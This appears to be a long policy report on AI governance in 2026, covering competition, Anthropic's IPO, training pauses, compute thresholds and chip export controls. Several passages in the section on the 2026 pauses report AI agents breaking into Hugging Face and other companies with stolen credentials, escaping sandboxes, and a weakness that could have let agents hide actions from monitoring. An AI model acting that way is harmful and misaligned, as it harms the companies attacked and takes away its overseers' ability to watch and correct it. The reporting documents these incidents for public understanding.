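The pressure depends on how easily a leader can lose its place. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6 to 12 months. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the second figure also roughly indicates how soon anyone can download a model with an ability that an American company has restricted. Amodei gave these figures to show that a delay his company had announced was a large sacrifice, which is a reason to treat them as one competitor's estimate.

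The autumn of 2026 fits his description. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released a new Opus model less than three weeks later. By late October Mowshowitz thought Anthropic "again" clearly had the best product, and he expected it to keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next models appeared. This is one commentator's view of quality, and the lead might have changed at different times if measured by revenue or test scores.

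Short leads reduce the value of any promise that applies only to a leader, such as Anthropic's promise to delay its work while it is well ahead. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

### What investors can and cannot do

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic would receive about $79.4 billion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*). The shares, priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

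The new shareholders cannot vote through faster releases on their own. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect or remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Google and Amazon, which own roughly 13% and 15% of the company, hold non-voting shares.

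These arrangements protect the founders' judgement more than any particular safety rule. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the Trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one devoted to AI safety. If the founders decide that safety requires moving faster, no outside shareholder can stop them, and the Trust may not be able to either.

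Investors still have influence through the share price. A low price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. By the end of November Anthropic's market value had fallen to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, below the $1.5 trillion at which it had sold the shares. AI stocks were falling generally, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors think of safety. But Goldman Sachs does not expect Anthropic to have a year of positive free cash flow until 2030, so the company may need investors' support for some time.

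OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and gave up more of its original structure as it raised capital. In its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before it did. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with the surplus going to the non-profit. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

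Removing the cap raised investors' potential gains, although a cap of 100 times their investment would have mattered only if OpenAI were enormously successful. The promise to assist a rival has never faced a clear test. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI out of concern for safety, but nobody has shown that Anthropic met that condition. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If he is right, no rival can get there first, and the promise has lapsed without OpenAI having to keep or break it.

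### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security hole to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back its larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August.

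OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

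The idle chips may have cost more, though probably still little by this industry's standards. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI). If 100,000 of them had sat idle for two weeks, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, they would have cost about $67 million. OpenAI presumably used many of them for other work. Losing time against rivals probably hurt OpenAI more, but that harm is much harder to estimate.

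OpenAI slowed Astra's release in early August because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing the release of one of its models for that reason.

Anthropic also had incidents that summer. It reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

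OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and some escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

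During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in safety evaluations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own listing in June, but Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting.

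On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

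Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

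Existing models stayed on sale, so the cost of the delay is the growth the new ones would have brought. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. If the delay pushed back all growth at that rate by six weeks, annualised revenue would be nearly $14 billion lower for as long as the lag lasted. That is probably an upper limit, because October followed a successful release and some growth comes from customers who adopt older models.

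| | Trigger | Length | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training, July–August | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for large runs | Smaller runs, evaluations, products | METR investigated the attack; the account of the pause is OpenAI's |
| Anthropic, training, summer | Claude took unauthorised actions in tests | Several weeks | Other training | The account is Anthropic's |
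| OpenAI, training, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Attempts to break the new defences | METR and Redwood Research had reviewed internal systems but not verified the fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor safety results | Open-ended | Work on later models | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic, pretraining and release, November | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks for pretraining | Sales of existing models, safety work | Anyone could see a missing release, but not a missing training run |

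Outside checks were limited. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this.

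Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic's delay might be an ordinary gap between models. The company could have just finished pretraining one generation and be using its chips to refine it. The staff transfers and new clusters make a purely cosmetic pause less likely, since they use real resources, but they don't show when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

### Leaders, incidents or values

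One explanation for this restraint is that market leaders have the money and the lead to hold back. Anthropic's restraint in November fits, since it had just raised a record sum and, in Mowshowitz's view, had the best product. It already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Anthropic also paused during the summer, in a quarter when Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI. And OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within a week of Anthropic releasing its new Opus model, when a company worried about its rank would most want a new product.

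A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, that any very rich company can afford to pause for a few weeks. The pauses of 2026 are no test of this because both companies were very rich. Each pause may also have reduced the competitive harm of the other. If OpenAI loses several weeks to security repairs, Anthropic can lose a similar amount of time without changing its position relative to OpenAI.

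Incidents explain more of the cases. Three of the five followed unauthorised actions by a company's own models, and a fourth followed bad test results. Amodei denied any such trigger for the November delay, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was AI's growing role in building its successors. He argued that every developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

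Exposure of an incident may matter as much as the incident itself, because a company that finds a problem privately has more choice about how to respond than one whose victim has already noticed. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI attributed it to its own models. Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries in September.

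The November delay is the best evidence that values play a part, because Anthropic gave up time when it had no recent incident to explain away. It also acted alone, although a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the registration document that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company would limit its pace only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Yet self-interest could have led to much the same decision. Better security protects the public from stolen models, and it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors. Amodei described the company's measures as a demonstration of its belief in the legislation he was proposing, so the delay also supported his political campaign. He announced the delay after investors had paid for their shares, and wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" made the decision, so it is unclear whether the company decided before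 or after the listing.

Amodei wants a law that would keep a much more capable new model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself an experimental waiting period of only 14 days, with an exemption for safety and security work. This is what one would expect from a company that believes in a restriction but fears bearing its full burden alone. A second unprompted delay, at a time when Anthropic had clearly fallen behind, would be much stronger evidence of its values than the first.

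### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how competition could strengthen safety commitments. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, a company first shows that a responsible practice is possible. Its published methods spread, good candidates prefer to work there, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing those candidates. Customers and the media can put similar pressure on rivals.

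His main evidence comes from recruiting. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He gives no numbers and names no practice, so outsiders can't check how often this happens or whether the interest leads to change. This pressure also works only for practices candidates can see. A published framework may attract applicants, but few of them will know how well the company protects its model weights.

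Some evidence suggests that AI companies imitate each other's safety commitments. Other companies' safety frameworks soon followed Anthropic's, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's September 2026 promise to admit embedded evaluators. But companies can just as easily imitate a competitor that weakens its commitments.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others up with more force, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. This matters for Mowshowitz's objection in his review of the essay, because a company that can influence others from second place has less reason to fight for first. The company's example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and the safety gains don't justify the added racing if, as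 Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think the company values. Rivals would then overestimate how much that practice matters to applicants. He also finds that the promise of employee-like access for evaluators has not been fully met in practice, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

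Dave Karpf makes a more political criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written in September. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and thinks that the industry will capture any monitoring that has no government force behind it.

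The November delay weakens part of this argument, since Anthropic postponed training, which is valuable. The listing still went ahead. Karpf's prediction about revisions has a precedent, since Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's position with some illustrative odds. Suppose a company believes that things will go well with a probability of 80% if it builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. The same odds can justify a short delay, however. If waiting raises the company's own chance of a good outcome to 85% but leads to the loss of first place with probability p, the overall chance becomes

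$$0.85(1-p) + 0.60\,p = 0.85 - 0.25\,p$$

This exceeds 80% as long as p is below one in five. Six weeks might meet that condition, but a year would not. However, every developer can believe it is the careful one. If they all do, each will consider long pauses reasonable only for the others, even if none of them is greedy.

### Staff as a source of pressure

Employees are harder to replace than most shareholders. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee. If a few senior researchers leave, the company loses their expertise and a rival may gain it. Staff can therefore influence a safety decision by objecting internally, speaking publicly or resigning.

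If KTVU's account is right, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of internal objections coinciding with a costly decision. The model's poor test results were also a reason to shelve it, so it is hard to say what the researchers' concerns would have achieved on their own.

Public pressure grew over the same months. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei adopted its title as the name of his goal. This shows the idea had reached him, though he credited faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack for his change of mind. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, echoing a warning from a former colleague, Jacob Coxon. Employees who say such things publicly make it harder for their company to describe a risky release as routine.

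Staff do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. He returned within days. The employees had overturned a decision by a non-profit board that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. Many of them held equity whose value depended on the company's survival.

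Anthropic's employees also have votes on certain matters through a special class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This favours people who have given wealth away, but their chosen charities still gain when the share price rises. Employees have been able to follow that price daily since the listing.

Staff are also among the few people who would know whether a pause is real. Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes under StanislavKrym's post, expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using its announced delay as cover for racing ahead. The more than 100 people changing teams will know whether their new work is genuine, but far fewer of them may be able to see whether pretraining has stopped, particularly now that Anthropic is moving its most sensitive models into restricted clusters.

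## Control of computing power

Cloud companies, as well as a developer's own staff, could tell whether an announced pause in training is real. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and the cloud companies that own the data centres can see how much power those chips draw. A government could therefore enforce a rule on the whole industry through a handful of chip owners. But developers and governments both need the owners' computing power, which puts the owners in a strong position to bargain over the rule.

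### Who has the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Nvidia chips account for over 60% of that capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Google leads with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

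Most of the biggest chip owners do not train the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies those developers' main suppliers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
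| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with some rented |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders cannot tell which had more compute. The figures also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025.

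AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will probably produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

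### Easy to inspect, hard to replace

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists four properties that make compute suitable for regulation: it is quantifiable, detectable and excludable, and its supply chain is concentrated. A regulator can count the operations in a training run, find a large data centre by its power use, and stop a violator from buying more chips. It can do none of this with an algorithm, which anyone can copy.

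These advantages mostly disappear once a model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development, and he concludes that governments have to act before a dangerous model is trained. Readers who do not want a halt can still accept his point about timing, because it applies equally to a rule that only requires tests, if a company can run the finished model in secret.

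Scarce compute also gives its owners leverage over the developers who rent it. Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic therefore depends on a direct rival. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI's safety record a failing grade.

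A supplier in this position could raise its prices, put other customers first or decline to renew a contract. It could threaten to do any of these to demand that a developer improve its security, or release a model sooner because the supplier's own cloud customers want it. Epoch AI's figures show that developers depend on their suppliers, but not that any supplier has used this dependence to change a safety decision. To spread the risk, OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave. But having several suppliers helps less when all of them are short of chips, and by May 2026 the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

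Owners of computing power have leverage over governments because a country that wants data centres has few companies to negotiate with, and those companies can build elsewhere. Herrera calls this ability to set the conditions under which others act "structural power", a term he borrows from the political economist Susan Strange. He does not test the concept, but the history of American chip controls provides some evidence for it.

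The five developers in the table used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rule that applied only to them would miss most of it. A reporting duty on the five largest owners would cover 71%. That may change as OpenAI and Anthropic grow. Epoch AI calculates that if the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast. In that scenario, inspectors would have only two companies to visit, but governments would find it very hard to do without either.

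### How a compute threshold decays

Lawmakers use training compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Running at 40% of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 100,000 H100 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁶.

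The number stays the same while developers learn to do more with less. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations to train today will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The table starts from a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP and adds an intermediate rate of 6.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Time until it falls below the EU's 10²⁵ |
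|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

After three years, the answers for the lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 8,000. The estimates vary partly because researchers compare different capabilities over different periods, and some count improvements in data and later training that others leave out. A rate measured over one year of fast progress may also not last for three. But even at the slowest rate, the computing power needed for the capability falls below the American thresholds almost at once and below the European one in about two years.

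The threshold can still cover the first model with a new ability, which usually comes from a developer with a great deal of compute. It misses later models that reach the same ability with less compute. The threshold therefore gives people time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use that time. If software companies use two years to fix the holes that an AI hacker could exploit, the later, unregulated models will do less damage. There may be no equivalent fix for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

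Barnett thinks any government that relies on compute thresholds must keep lowering them and watch ever smaller clusters, because developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on machines that nobody monitors. Developers might also split one training run across several permitted sites. He therefore thinks that lasting restraint would also require restricting some AI research, which is far more intrusive than limiting chips.

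Even people who want strict international limits disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, and one of the four would regulate training from 10²² FLOP.

### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

A model can also become more capable without much more training compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning and letting the model use more compute when it answers.

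California's law counts the operations a developer spends on reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward its threshold, but it gives them no extra weight. Both methods can add a lot of ability with few operations, so a model can improve considerably and stay below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer that stopped pretraining at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could add a further 1% and still be below the threshold of 10²⁶. Very large reinforcement learning runs, however, would push a model over it.

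*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to compute spent at run time. A model trained with less compute can compensate at run time by writing out longer chains of reasoning, or by producing many answers and selecting the best. In the paper's illustrative example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training FLOP when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ when it uses these methods. The user has to pay for the extra compute on every task, which matters little to a state that wants to plan one attack but might deter a criminal who wants to run thousands of attacks.

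*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a measure that includes both, a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$I = a\log C_{\text{train}} + b\log C_{\text{run}}$$

When the score weights training and run-time compute equally, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much at run time. But users choose how long a model runs, often after its release, so one model would have many scores. A regulator would have to decide which to use and then check that nobody exceeded it. Barnett offers some reassurance, since dangerous amounts of run-time compute might require large clusters that inspectors would already be watching.

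In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Most of the expense goes into the larger model and may not be counted in the smaller model's total. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Developers can also reuse parts of an existing model or expand it instead of training a new one from the start.

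*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest when models below the threshold are exempt from all duties, and weaker when the threshold only determines which models get a closer look and regulators have other ways to identify models below it that need one.

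### Larger training runs, revenue tests and updating powers

Growth in training runs pushes ordinary models above a compute threshold, even as efficiency gains let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest language-model training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, though it has limited data on closed models since early 2025. If its compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer whose runs are now a hundredth the size of the leader's will match the leader's current runs in about three years. A threshold that once covered only a few leaders will then apply to many companies, some well behind the frontier.

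Given these two trends, a regulator that wants to cover only the leading models should raise the threshold over time, while one that worries about a particular dangerous ability should lower it. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP. In three years the largest run would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while today's frontier capability would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate of efficiency gain. The first number is about 2,500 times the second.

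A revenue test spares universities and small companies from heavier duties if they train large models once chips become cheap. California reserves those duties for developers that cross the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and New York's amended law follows the same approach. But the test does nothing to catch a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it lightens the duties of a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue. Such a company may be under more pressure to take risks than an established one.

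Powers to update the rules could help with both aims. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The European power is therefore quicker to use, but it still requires officials who know that a small, dangerous model exists and are willing to act. Every revision also gives companies another chance to argue for a higher threshold.

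### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls have more to do with military and economic rivalry than with AI safety, but they help determine who can train a frontier model. Their terms have changed repeatedly during commercial and diplomatic bargaining.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, recounts how companies and allied governments protested, and how the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, so for eighteen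 months the rule remained in the regulations but had no effect. Because the protests and the change of government happened at about the same time, it is hard to say whether either alone would have stopped the rule.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the US government nevertheless required a licence to sell it to China, which stopped the sales. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues them, publicly linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. His statement is stronger evidence of bargaining than the timing alone. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

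Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to sales of the faster H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the January 2026 rule, in which BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the US faced a 25% tariff. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended it, saying controls should "evolve with changes in technology". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said he had also pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

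The looser rule had little effect at first, because China restricted the imports. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November, some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so by peak speed that stock equalled nearly a third of Epoch AI's estimate of China's total compute at the end of 2025. For several months, Beijing's policy of favouring its own chipmakers limited China's access to these chips more than Washington's controls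 did.

Nvidia itself then stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, telling analysts on 17 November but giving no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended in October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Huang, the most vocal advocate of the exports, had lost his post the week before.

Two days later a stricter American rule took effect. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import, and BIS had advised that export rules did not cover such services. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,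 unless the customer is an American company.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. On the earlier assumptions about speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than five months for 3.7 × 10²⁴ and about 18 days for 4.6 × 10²³. A limit on chips therefore weakens over time in the same way as a limit on training compute. Within three years, a customer could stay below the chip limit and train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

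The November rule tightened controls days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so trade talks don't always loosen them. Trump seemed reluctant. Asked about divisions in his administration, he said nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, interprets that attribution as a sign of a split between agencies. So the balance of power inside the government may explain the timing better than the balance between the two countries.

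The rule may not last in its present form. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that the agency doubted it already had that authority. China has threatened countermeasures, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. Trump has also suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Under such a policy, China could buy better chips with each new American generation, even if the principle behind the controls never changed.

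### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It voluntarily promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". The same month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

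Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. That summer, after a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise, he wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise of the previous July, but that promise was for research on superintelligent AI. The new wording could also cover compute used to test a product or filter its answers.

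Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute also grew, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If "secured to date" meant roughly 103,000, the promised 20% was about 21,000, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. If the promise covers 20% of all current compute, it comes to about 350,000. The original base may have been larger than 103,000, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It was also unclear whether the team should get a fifth of that compute every year or a fifth spread over four years.

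OpenAI has not published figures that would settle whether it kept either version. The accounts of refused requests come from unnamed people and from Leike, who had just resigned over disagreements with the company's leadership. But the accounts agree, and Altman's replies did not say how much compute the team had received. The cause is less certain than the shortage. ChatGPT's growth had made every chip more valuable to the product teams, and Sutskever had lost influence after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how many chip-hours the team requested and received each month, since a company that rations its chips has to keep some record of who uses them.

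## Military and security demands by governments on company rules

A government can press a company to change its rules both as a customer and as a state with the power to punish. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used both kinds of pressure on Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the punishment that followed.

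Anthropic's two conditions limit what customers may do with an existing model, and customers accept them by contract. They are separate from the promises about catastrophic risk in safety frameworks, so a company can keep its limits on use while weakening those promises. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pause promise, took effect on the day the defense secretary gave the company his ultimatum.

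### What the law lets a government do

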